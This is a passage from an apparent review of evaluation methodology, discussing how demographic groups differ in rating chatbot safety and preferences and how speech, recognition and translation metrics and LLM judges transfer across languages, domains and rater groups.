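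Groups can differ in accuracy as well as opinion. In POPQUORN's reading-comprehension task, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had finished only high school, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. A developer who wants a metric for correct answers has no reason to make it reproduce the target population's mistakes.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of uneven numbers by asking every rater to judge every item. The 123 raters, all Americans, judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. A conversation counted as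 unsafe for a rater if they answered "yes" to any of the detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy.

Screening can change who is in the sample. Here it removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women. Fast, uniform answers are good reasons to exclude a rater, but excluding people for disagreement is riskier. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a related analysis, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) combined these ratings with a larger set from India and the United States. They also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign, but checked the flagged raters by hand before removing any. Without that check, such a rule could exclude people whose views a diverse panel is supposed to include.

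In DICES, a trust-and-safety expert disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. The expert called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority considered them safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%. This imbalance suggests that the expert was stricter, but does not by itself imply that the expert would rank the conversations differently by severity. Counting a conversation as unsafe when, for example, a third of raters object might remove many of the disagreements.

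Groups sometimes differed widely on particular conversations. In one, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called this unsafe, and they suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans may explain the gap. With 23 Black and 25 White raters, the 95% margin of error for the 34-point difference is about 27 points. They chose this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations a few gaps this large would appear by chance. This gap is more credible than most because the conversation bears directly on one group's history.

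Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters and 1,340 conversations with a multilevel model, which gives every rater and every conversation its own baseline. Unlike the POPQUORN analysis, this accounts for unusually strict individuals. Across all conversations, raters' race alone made little clear difference to their ratings. The probability of any difference between men and women was 89% under the model, but the probability of a large one was 38%.

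Combinations of traits mattered more. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, whereas South Asian women were considerably more likely than White raters of either gender to rate it unsafe. Averaging over all women or all Asian raters would hide such differences. The estimates are uncertain, however, because only 24 raters were East Asian. Adding combinations of race with other traits raised the share of variation explained by the model's group-level factors from 28.1% to 29.7%. This share is not purely demographic, because it includes the effect of the data-collection stage, which was the largest of all.

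The model also showed a strong effect of age, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The main text reports 35% fewer "safe" ratings with each step from a younger generation to an older one, while according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fall with age. In the lynching example, 67% of raters in Generation X or older called the conversation unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z.

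### Which chatbots people prefer

Safety ratings concern deliberately difficult conversations, whereas *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) covers more ordinary use. Its survey, HUMAINE, involved 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and 28 language models, all since superseded. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, they picked the better model overall, or called a tie, and compared the two on four narrower qualities.

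The researchers filled quotas for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Their statistical model extends the Bradley–Terry–Luce model to allow for ties. The advantage of model i over model j for a given participant is

η = θ_i − θ_j + (d_age + d_ethnicity + d_politics) / √3,

where θ is a model's general appeal and each d is the extra advantage that i has over j among people in the participant's group. Because the group effects are simply added together, this formula cannot represent a preference found only in a combination of groups, such as older Black voters. The DICES results suggest that such combinations may matter. HUMAINE also has no quotas for gender or education.

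Age divided participants most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. In the United States, it came first in the younger group and fifth in the older group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries. A buyer who wanted only the most popular model could therefore often have relied on the overall ranking.

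If an age group had ranked the 28 models at random, the average shift would have been (28² − 1)/(3 × 28), or 9.3 places, rather than 2.8. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, an average of 2.8 places corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.91 with the overall ranking. The same calculation gives 0.97 for politics and 0.98 for ethnicity. These figures are close to the correlations between English-speaking and Japanese listeners, which most readers would take as evidence of agreement. The average shift describes the same data as the correlation but draws attention to the models that moved rather than to the general order. The young and the old may differ more from each other than either does from the whole. On the same bell-curve assumption, if each model's shift among the old were equal and opposite to its shift among the young, the correlation between the two groups would be about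 0.6.

Some of the movement is noise, because the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and small differences in scores could shift them several places. But model ranks moved about half as much across ethnic and political groups, which had similar quotas, and this suggests that the age effect is more than noise. Older participants also declared ties more often than the youngest (12.5% compared with 9.7%).

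Petrova and colleagues present HUMAINE as an alternative to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where website visitors compare two anonymous models and vote. These voters are self-selected, and the site does not record who they are. If young enthusiasts cast most of the votes, the ranking will lean towards their taste, and nobody can correct this by reweighting, because the size of each group is unknown. HUMAINE can at least adjust its results to census figures. But Petrova and colleagues do not measure how much rankings by self-selected voters differ from rankings by their own participants.

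HUMAINE's participants are also self-selected, though in a different way. They joined Prolific to earn money from studies and were paid £9 an hour. Quotas ensure that enough of them are over 55, but not that they resemble other people over 55 in their experience with computers. Paid participants may also ask different questions from people who need an answer. Participants sought information in about 72% of the conversations and technical help in only 2.4%. A programmer choosing a model might learn more from a leaderboard whose voters include many programmers.

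The three authors work for Prolific, which sells participant recruitment and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that careful recruitment changes the results. They have published the data and code, so others can check the analysis. Pei and Jurgens also thank Prolific for supporting POPQUORN.

### Variation between individuals

Other evidence suggests that group membership reveals little about how a particular person will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including the DICES ratings and both POPQUORN rating tasks, for a total of 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict each person's rating of each text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a unique rater ID, or both.

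When the test contained new texts but familiar raters, the demographic details improved the predictions somewhat, and the identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. When the raters were new, neither helped noticeably. To explain the contrast, Orlikowski and colleagues divide the familiar raters into those with a unique combination of traits and those who shared a common one. The demographic details helped mainly with the first group. If only one rater is a Hispanic man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those details identify him, so the model can learn his personal habits without learning anything about Hispanic men in general.

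This is good evidence against asking a language model to imitate "a woman aged 60" and using its answers in place of real women's, but weaker evidence that groups do not differ. DICES, for example, has only 104 raters from whom to learn the effects of four traits and their combinations. Groups can also differ on average even when knowing someone's group barely helps predict their choices. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group prefer transcript A. Knowing someone's group raises the accuracy of a guess from 50% to 55% and explains only 1% of the variation in choices. Yet the two groups have opposite majorities, and a metric fitted to one would pick the wrong transcript for the other. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which raters' traits alone explained less than 10% of the variation in several datasets, which is compatible with many such reversals or with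 none.

Most disagreement occurs within groups, so a developer who fills every demographic quota will still produce a metric that contradicts many individuals' ratings in each group. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model given raters' ID numbers was better at predicting the spread of opinions on divisive texts, which suggests that developers should keep each person's ratings linked rather than record only a group label.

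Gender is a useful check on claims about group differences because most datasets contain plenty of men and women. POPQUORN found no significant difference between them for offensiveness and a very small one for politeness. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues also found no relevant association with annotator gender across several language tasks. By contrast, *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) reports that women's toxicity scores for comments were on average 0.043 lower than men's, a tiny difference whose confidence interval excludes zero. Women also agreed with one another slightly less than men did (0.468 compared with 0.494 on a standard agreement measure). Classifiers trained on men's and on women's ratings relied on many of the same words and phrases.

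In *P1SCO* (2026), a study of how people label social-media posts, men applied more labels than women and used them in different proportions. The difference was clearer for posts from Reddit and YouTube than for those from Instagram, so gender may hardly matter for some material. The question is more open for speech-quality ratings, where researchers have largely overlooked the listener's gender, according to *MOS-Bias* (2026).

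These results suggest that gender has small effects on average, with exceptions for particular content. Orlikowski and colleagues observe that demographic effects seem strongest when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when gay and transgender people rate homophobic comments. A dataset of miscellaneous posts can therefore show almost no average difference between groups even if they disagree sharply on a minority of items.

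### What the designs can detect

The studies differ greatly in how small a difference between groups they could notice. If individual raters in both groups vary equally in strictness, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups' averages is at least

1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

times the standard deviation between raters, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters. For HUMAINE, which recorded choices rather than ratings, the table uses the smallest number of comparisons in any group as a rough equivalent.

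| Study and groups | Size of each group | Margin of error (standard deviations) | What the groups judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodecMOS-Accent, American and English listeners | 19 and 3 | 1.22 | clips from the same systems |
| DICES, White and Black raters | 25 and 23 | 0.57 | the same 350 conversations |
| Singing challenge, English-speaking and Japanese listeners | 40 and 319 | 0.33 | clips from the same systems |
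| HUMAINE, any two groups | at least 1,848 each | 0.06 | their own conversations with the same models |

HUMAINE is by far the most precise, but its participants chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about creative writing, a model that was good at creative writing would rank higher among the young even if everyone had the same taste in answers. The cause of the difference hardly matters to a developer choosing a chatbot for older customers, because those customers will bring their own topics too. But it matters a great deal to someone fitting a metric, because the metric needs older annotators if tastes differ, while young annotators could judge older people's conversations well if only the topics differ.

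Everyone in DICES judged the same conversations, so the dataset can separate the two explanations. It can also show whether groups rank the conversations differently or only apply different thresholds. But it has too few raters to establish a group difference on most individual conversations, and it covers only exchanges in which people set out to provoke the chatbot. The listening tests used comparable clips for both groups, so differences in content are unlikely to explain their results. However, the Japanese and English-speaking listeners differed in language, culture and recruitment company, so the correlation between the two groups cannot show which of these caused the remaining disagreement.

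Combining the designs would fill much of the gap. Researchers could show the same sample of pairs from the published HUMAINE conversations to several hundred people from each age group, repeating some pairs to measure each person's consistency. That would show how much of the 2.8-place shift comes from taste, from topics and from chance.

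## Transfer tests: new languages, domains and systems

A transfer test checks whether a metric fitted to one set of human judgements also agrees with another. Researchers apply the unchanged metric to a new language, subject or generation of systems, and collect human ratings of the same outputs. If the metric agrees with these ratings about as well as it did with the original ones, it has generalised at least to that setting.

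The results are hard to interpret because a new language usually brings new raters, new texts and new errors at once. If a metric trained on English agrees less well with Swedish listeners, the cause may be different tastes, unfamiliar distortions in the Swedish recordings, or noisier ratings. Noise alone can produce a large drop, because correlations shrink with the square root of the ratings' reliability. A metric that would correlate at 0.8 with perfect ratings correlates at 0.51 with ratings whose reliability is 0.4. A fair test therefore needs a human-agreement baseline, which measures how well people agree with one another on the same material.

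### Speech quality in five other languages

NISQA is a neural network that predicts a speech recording's mean opinion score, which is the average of listeners' quality ratings, normally on a scale from 1 to 5. *Language Barriers* (Wardah, Koçak Büyüktaş and colleagues, 2025) trained a new copy of NISQA on 49,062 English samples and tested it on recordings in five other languages. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, in rating points.

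| Language | Samples | Distortion conditions | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 3,072 | 60 | 0.835 | 0.568 |
| French | 3,299 | 56 | 0.826 | 0.518 |
| German | 27,887 | 125 | 0.800 | 0.499 |
| Dutch | 1,035 | 59 | 0.798 | 0.539 |
| Swedish | 3,442 | 234 | 0.673 | 0.627 |
| English (scores from an algorithm) | 28,914 | 2,295 | 0.718 | 0.280 |

NISQA's low English error in the last column, about half that in the other languages, is no evidence that it works better in English. Wardah and colleagues had used all their human-rated English recordings for training, so the English test scores came from another algorithm, not from listeners. Those scores also varied very little. By the formula applied earlier to the singing ratings, NISQA's typical error must be at least √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the scores, so the English figures imply a standard deviation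 of at most about 0.40. Giving every English recording the average score would therefore produce a typical error of 0.40 or less, which is smaller than NISQA's error in any other language. NISQA's correlation was also higher in four of the five other languages than in English.

Mandarin has the highest correlation but also the second-largest error. This could happen if the Mandarin ratings were more spread out, since the same formula gives a maximum standard deviation of 1.03 points for Mandarin and 0.83 for German. It could also happen if the predictions were consistently too high or too low. Wardah and colleagues reduced such differences by fitting a curve that aligned the predictions with human ratings. A developer without ratings in a new language cannot do this, so errors in practice would probably be larger.

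Transfer failed most clearly on Swedish, where both NISQA and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), a metric with a different design, did worst. AST's correlation there was 0.649. This suggests that the cause lies in the Swedish data rather than in NISQA, but it is not necessarily the language. The Swedish recordings cover almost four times as many distortion conditions as the Mandarin ones, and different laboratories prepared the recordings and ran the listening tests.

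Wardah and colleagues suggest that Mandarin's use of pitch makes the quality of Mandarin speech easier to predict. The evidence is weak because it comes from only one tonal language and four Mandarin databases. For interruptions in the sound, NISQA's correlation in Mandarin was 0.815 and AST's was 0.550, so the result also depends heavily on the metric. Naderi and colleagues used the same listeners and distortions for every language, and found that average scores for different languages rose and fell almost exactly together. The Swedish result is therefore more likely to come from differences between laboratories and distortions than from the language itself.

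### Newer speech synthesisers

UTMOS, which predicts how natural synthetic speech sounds, was trained on speech from systems built no later than 2020, but it has also worked well on newer ones. Huang and colleagues applied it to the newer systems in CodecMOS-Accent, the dataset of accented English described earlier. Across systems, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with listeners' average naturalness ratings.

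Three systems in this test were so poor that they would count as outliers under the rule Mathur and colleagues used for translation. Without them, the correlation recalculated from the published averages is 0.90. UTMOS therefore also separates the better systems well, unlike some translation metrics, whose correlations fell sharply once the outliers were removed.

Huang and colleagues found the result surprising. They suggest that the older training data already contained many high-quality recordings from single-speaker synthesis, a simpler task than imitating an arbitrary voice. If so, the newer systems' speech falls within the range of quality in UTMOS's training data, even though their methods are new. The result may not hold for future systems whose speech falls outside that range or has new kinds of faults.

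UTMOS was less reliable on other measures. For single clips, the correlation was only 0.65, although some of the shortfall must be noise, because each clip's rating averaged about five answers. UTMOS scored Orpheus-TTS at 3.65, while listeners gave it 2.78. A developer could use UTMOS to rank most of these systems, but using it to discard individual clips or set a pass mark would be risky. The test covered only English speech and mostly American listeners, so it provides no evidence about listeners in other languages.

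### Word errors, character errors and word formation

The choice between word error rate (WER) and character error rate depends partly on how a language builds and spells its words. If a recogniser transcribes the Māori sentence "He rorohiko utu nui tāku" with "roro hiko" instead of "rorohiko", a spelling that native speakers also accept, it has replaced one word and added another. The WER is 2/5, or 40%, but the character error rate is only 4.2%, because the transcripts differ by a single space. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) gives similar examples from other languages, including two acceptable spellings of one Malayalam sentence that differ by 75% in words and 9.1% in characters. Languages such as Malayalam can join several words into one, and WER may count a small difference at the join as several errors. Chinese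 and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program must decide where each word ends before WER can be calculated.

Normalisation can remove some of these differences by converting transcripts to a standard form before scoring, but each language needs its own rules, and many have no established ones.

Thennal D K and colleagues had 20 raters per language score transcripts of 50 recordings in English, Malayalam and Arabic. Raters heard each recording, saw the correct transcript and scored the output of four recognisers from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each metric's ranking of the four transcripts with the human ranking. The last column of the table converts the published measure of agreement, Kendall's W, into the average rank correlation between two raters, using the formula (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of raters.

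| Language | WER and raters | Character error rate and raters | Two raters (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Malayalam | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Arabic | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Character error rate did better in all three languages. Both metrics seem to do worst in Arabic, but the Arabic raters also agreed least with each other. Relative to rater agreement, the weakest results are in Malayalam. This comparison is rough, because correlations with an average of 20 people are normally higher than correlations with individuals, and Thennal D K and colleagues do not specify which they calculated. The raters also differed between languages. All the English and Malayalam raters were native speakers, but the Arabic raters included advanced learners, because the researchers recruited at universities in India and New Zealand and could not find enough native Arabic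 speakers there.

The instructions also affected the results. When the researchers normalised the English transcripts, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.36 for WER and from 0.75 to 0.51 for character error rate. Normalisation usually brings metrics closer to human judgement, but these instructions told raters to deduct about 0.1 points for a punctuation error and to give different scores to any two transcripts that differed at all. Standard normalisation removes punctuation and capitalisation, so the metrics probably lost information that the raters had used.

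Even in English, it is not settled which of the two metrics is better. The larger English study by Kim, Le and colleagues favoured WER over character error rate. The studies used different recognisers, instructions and methods of comparison, so a developer should not assume that one of these metrics is best for a whole language, let alone for all languages.

In languages that use pitch to distinguish words, a recogniser may get every letter right but put the wrong tone mark on a vowel. Character error rate does not separate these tone errors from misspellings. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the character errors in its transcripts were tone errors, and proposes counting them separately. Separate counts could show that two recognisers with the same character error rate make very different mistakes, but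 establishing which mistakes are worse would require ratings from readers of those languages.

### Learned translation metrics in African languages

Transfer is a particular concern for metrics trained on ratings, because they can learn patterns specific to the languages in the training data. COMET, a widely used family of translation metrics, illustrates how this happens. Each training example contains a source text s, a machine translation t, a reference translation r and a human score y. An encoder, a language model already trained on text in many languages, converts the three texts into embeddings. A smaller network combines the embeddings into a predicted score, f(s, t, r), and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared errors:

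Σ (f(s, t, r) − y)².

According to Lavie and colleagues, COMET-22 learned mainly from direct assessments that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019. It will score a translation into any language, including languages it had no ratings for. Whether that score is useful depends on both the text used to train the encoder and the ratings used to train the metric.

*AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) introduced AfriCOMET, a version of COMET whose encoder was adapted to African languages. It was trained on ratings from well-resourced languages, but its rank correlation with new human ratings for 13 African languages was 0.441, the best result at the time. However, *IrokoBench* (2024), a benchmark for African languages, reports that AfriCOMET's scores did not follow translation quality in Lingala, Twi and Wolof, which were missing from the encoder's training text. In Twi, a version of AfriCOMET that uses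 no reference translations had a rank correlation of 0.060 with human judgements.

A larger test, *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025), compared metrics with 12,768 human ratings of translations from English, French or Portuguese into 11 African languages. The table gives rank correlations for single sentences, averaged over the language pairs.

| Metric | Encoder or model | Human ratings used in training | Rank correlation |
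|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | general multilingual encoder | mainly WMT | 0.363 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | encoder adapted to African languages | well-resourced languages | 0.552 |
| SSA-COMET | same as AfriCOMET 1.1 | also African languages | 0.630 |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3 | WMT | 0.467 |
| chrF | none (fixed formula) | none | 0.506 |

AfriCOMET 1.1's correlation was 0.19 higher than COMET-22's, probably mostly because of its better encoder. Adding African ratings raised the correlation by a further 0.08. This suggests that a metric trained on ratings in one language can work in another if its encoder represents the new language well. The two general-purpose trained metrics lacked such an encoder and were less accurate than chrF, which only counts shared character sequences.

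Some of SSA-COMET's gain from African ratings may be specific to this test, because its extra training examples came from the same dataset as the test items, with the same rating procedure and the same kind of news texts. That part of the gain would not show that the metric evaluates African languages better in general. Testing it on ratings that another team collected from other speakers would help to settle this.

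The averages also hide large differences between languages. Across the metrics in the main comparison, the average rank correlation was 0.491 for translations from Portuguese into Nyanja but 0.147 for those into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. The source language and the four translation systems were the same for both, so neither explains the gap. But only one person rated each translation, so Li and colleagues have no baseline for how well human raters agree. The low figure for Emakhuwa could reflect poor metrics, inconsistent ratings or both.

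Comparisons between years have similar problems. WMT (2026) introduced harder texts and new languages in 2025, then adopted a contrastive form of error span annotation for the 2026 round. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, describes a new segment-level measure for that round, based on the correlation between differences in scores. A change in a metric's results from 2025 to 2026 therefore does not by itself show whether the metric has improved.

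### New subjects with the same annotators

Changing the subject but not the language allows a cleaner test, because the same people can judge both kinds of text. An early study, *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and Currey, 2024), found that trained metrics did worse on biomedical texts than on the kinds of text used to train them. But the annotators and translation systems also differed between the datasets, as *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) points out.

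Schmidt and colleagues kept both constant. Six systems translated English texts into German, Korean and Chinese, and for each language the same annotators judged three kinds of text:

- news from WMT, on which developers train and test most metrics
- documents from the European Medicines Agency
- log entries by shift workers in chemical and pharmaceutical plants.

At least two annotators judged every translation, so the researchers could calculate human agreement separately for each subject. All the metrics worked without reference translations, which are rarely available for a new subject.

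On single segments, the metrics appeared to transfer well. For Chinese, agreement between annotators and Remedy, a metric trained on pairwise preferences, rose from 0.62 on news to 0.69 on the plant logs. In all three languages and subjects, at least one metric's agreement with annotators was within about 0.05 of the agreement between two annotators.

Comparisons of whole systems gave different results. On news, agreement between metrics and annotators was typically 0.85 to 0.91, close to the agreement among the annotators. In the main comparison on the plant logs, the metrics' agreement with annotators was 0.78 to 0.83, while agreement among the annotators was 0.96. The metrics' agreement on the logs would seem good without the human figure, but people found the systems easy to tell apart, and the metrics still ranked some of them wrongly.

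Noise explains why the problem was hard to see on single segments. Suppose an annotator picks the better of two translations with probability p and a metric does so with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When p is 0.7, a metric with a q of 0.9 agrees with the annotator 66% of the time, and one with a q of 0.8 does so 62% of the time. When p is 0.98, the figures are 88% and 79%. Noisy annotators can therefore shrink a real difference of 10 points to 4. Agreement between humans is also not a strict upper limit on a metric's agreement with them. Under the same formula, two annotators with a p of 0.7 agree with each other only 58% of the time, less often than either metric agrees with them.

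Schmidt and colleagues showed the effect of noise by averaging ratings of the German translations. The table gives accuracy on pairs of translations, allowing for ties.

| Comparison | News | Medical documents |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Average of two annotators with average of two others | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Metrics with one annotator | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Metrics with average of four annotators | 0.60 | 0.53 |

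Averaging human ratings improved agreement between people by about the same amount for news and medical documents. The metrics' agreement with people rose by 0.06 on news but only 0.03 on medical documents, so more of their disagreement with people there came from their own errors than on news. Averaging the scores of four metrics brought no meaningful improvement, which suggests that the metrics tend to make the same mistakes and that a developer cannot rely on a second metric to catch the errors of the first.

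Averaging the scores of several segments translated by the same system is a cheaper way to reduce noise. On news, averaging over groups of three raised agreement between annotators from 0.55 to 0.70, and the metrics' agreement with annotators rose similarly. On the plant logs, agreement between annotators approached 1.0 as the groups grew, while the metrics' agreement with them levelled off at around 0.8.

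The mistakes also followed a pattern. On German medical documents, annotators strongly preferred the commercial system DeepL to the open-source system X-ALMA, but the metrics trained on human scores rated X-ALMA well above DeepL. This reversal did not occur in Korean or Chinese. The trained metrics also scored the plant logs an average of 0.37 standard deviations lower than the annotators did. One of these metrics, xCOMET, marks suspected errors in a translation. On the logs, it marked 80% of the text that annotators had marked, but they had marked only 23% of the text it marked. When one annotator was compared with another, both figures were 53%. xCOMET seems to have marked unfamiliar technical language as errors.

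Schmidt and colleagues have good evidence that metrics do worse on the plant logs than the raw scores suggest, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Six systems form only 15 pairs, and reversing one clear result lowers the system-level score by about 0.07, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.78 to 0.83 amounts to two or three reversed pairs. Results from three languages add support, but they involve the same six systems. The plant logs are also confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat that part of the analysis.

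The human baseline describes only the annotators who took part, who were students aged 20 to 25 for German and professional translators for Korean and Chinese. Plant workers, who would have to act on the translated logs, might care less than these annotators about clumsy grammar and more about a wrong part name. A metric that matched the annotators perfectly could still mislead the workers.

Meme translations are a more extreme case. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compares ways of translating Russian memes into English with AI, including translation with and without a prior analysis of the joke. Three neural metrics that had done well at WMT showed near-zero or negative correlations with the human scores. They tended to rank translation without the analysis among the best methods and translation with it among the worst, the reverse of the human ranking. The metrics gave higher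 scores to wording close to the source, which often loses the joke. One person gave all the human scores, so we don't know how far others would agree about what is funny.

### LLM judges across languages

LLM judges need no human ratings for training, so they might transfer more easily. The study of medical documents and plant logs offers some support for this. GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4o to judge translations, did not score the plant logs systematically too high or too low, but it still overrated X-ALMA on them. Schmidt and colleagues recommend LLM judges for comparing quality across subjects. This is reasonable advice about the level of the scores, but it does not mean that the rankings are reliable.

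Results for low-resource languages, which have little digital text, are less encouraging. In the test by Li and colleagues, the entry mr7.2.1 used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, prompted to score seven aspects of a translation and then give an overall score. Its rank correlation with human ratings on the 11 African languages was 0.380, below chrF's 0.506 and SSA-COMET's 0.630. A larger or newer model might do better, but for these languages, training on relevant ratings clearly helped more than prompting this model.

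Larger models also had this problem at WMT in 2025. GPT-4.1's system-level accuracy averaged 0.849 over the 14 language pairs with reference translations and 0.725 over the other two, English–Italian and English–Maasai. Claude 4's fell from 0.833 to 0.729. Neither judge used references, so the lack of them cannot explain the drop. But the second average combines Italian, which is well resourced, with Maasai, which is not, so it does not show how much of the drop is due to Maasai. On single segments, both judges did slightly better on these two pairs than on the other 14.

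*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares LLM judges with human annotators who marked errors in translations of long web texts. For most language pairs that include English, the judges agreed with annotators about as well as annotators agreed with each other, except for DeepSeek-V3.1, which did worse. For pairs without English, most of them low-resource, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B usually agreed with annotators more than annotators agreed with each other.

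The main reason is that the annotators agreed much less with each other on those pairs. The paper suggests that they may have lacked expertise or training. In the formula above, two annotators with a p of 0.6 agree 52% of the time, and a judge with a q of 0.7 agrees with each of them 54% of the time, so the judge beats the baseline even though it is wrong 30% of the time. A human-agreement baseline is therefore most informative when the annotators are competent, but competent annotators are hardest to find for the languages in which metrics most need checking.

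Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence of accuracy. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, three LLM judges and three people scored the same material.

| Pairs of raters | Correlation |
|---|---|
| two LLM judges | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| two people | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| an LLM judge and either of two of the people | 0.59 to 0.70 |

If the judges and the people were measuring the same quality, each with independent noise, the correlation between a judge and a person should be about √(0.83 × 0.70), or 0.76. The six published correlations for those two people average 0.64, so the judges seem to share some standards or errors that the people do not. These figures combine all the languages in the benchmark, so the mismatch may be much larger in some of them.

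Scores are even more consistent when the same judge repeats the rating. *Hy-MT3* reports that ten people's scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points, compared with 3.31 points for ten runs of TransRubric, an automatic evaluator built on a language model. But people differ in taste, strictness and attention, while runs of one program differ only by chance. A fairer comparison would be with one person who rates the same translation ten times. If the ten people disagree because they want different things from a translation, an evaluator that gives nearly the same score every time applies one standard to all of them without resolving their disagreement.

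## Audits of LLM judges and reward models

Researchers audit a judge or reward model by comparing its scores with ratings from several groups of people to find out whose standard it applies. In most audits, LLM judges match White annotators' ratings better than Black annotators' ratings. However, much of the measured gap arises because each text has more White annotators than Black ones, and the audits cannot show whether the rest is due to who supplied the training data.

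### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

The most detailed audit, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, which have only been pretrained to predict text. The other 12 were instruct models, which have also been tuned to follow requests.

Human annotators rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets, all on five-point scales. The comments and emails came from POPQUORN, the American dataset described earlier. Occhipinti and colleagues report 43,402 ratings in total by 971 annotators, although their figures for the three tasks add up to 47,740 ratings. They left out groups with too few annotators, including Hispanic and non-binary people.

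For each text, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the five answers with the spread of answers in each group. Comparing averages would have missed some disagreements. Four men rated one comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women were much more divided.

Earth mover's distance (EMD) captures this difference. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If p_j and q_j are the shares of answer j in the two distributions and K is the number of possible answers, then

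EMD(p, q) = Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} | Σ_{j≤k} p_j − Σ_{j≤k} q_j |.

In words, one adds up the differences between the running totals. For the abortion comment, the calculation is as follows.

| Share of ratings | At most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Women | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to 1, so turning the men's ratings into the women's means moving each rating by one step on average. Occhipinti and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity score,

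s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1),

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions at opposite ends of the scale. Here it is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

### Whose ratings the judges match

When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models were on average more similar to White annotators than to Black annotators, by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruct models. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about 36% of the probability one step further. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was also closest to college-educated annotators. Gender made almost no difference, with average gaps below 0.01. Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruct models were closest to the youngest.

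These averages have exceptions. On offensiveness, only nine of the 12 instruct models were closer to White than to Black annotators, and the average gap was 0.023. Nine of the 12 were also closest to people with a high-school education or less. On politeness, Asian annotators were the closest racial group for half of the instruct models.

As with the POPQUORN correlations discussed earlier, having about six White annotators and one Black annotator per comment can create a gap by itself. Suppose that people in every group are equally likely to answer 2 or 3, and that a judge correctly gives each answer a probability of 50%. When the judge is compared with a single annotator, half of its probability is always one step away from that person's answer, so s is 0.875. When it is compared with six annotators, s averages 0.961. The judge would seem 0.086 closer to White annotators, which is almost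 the whole published gap for base models, even though the groups have the same opinions.

This problem doesn't affect a judge that puts all its probability on one answer. Its EMD is the average distance between that answer and the annotators' ratings, and the expected value is the same for one annotator as for six. Instruct models usually concentrate their probability on one or two answers, so the number of annotators distorts their scores less. The fall from 0.089 to 0.047 is therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning reduces racial bias.

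Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this distortion by randomly keeping one rating per group for each text and averaging over 20 draws. The gaps for base models shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The gaps for instruct models also shrank, but every instruct model remained closer to White annotators. The researchers therefore rightly rely on the order of the groups, not the size of the gaps.

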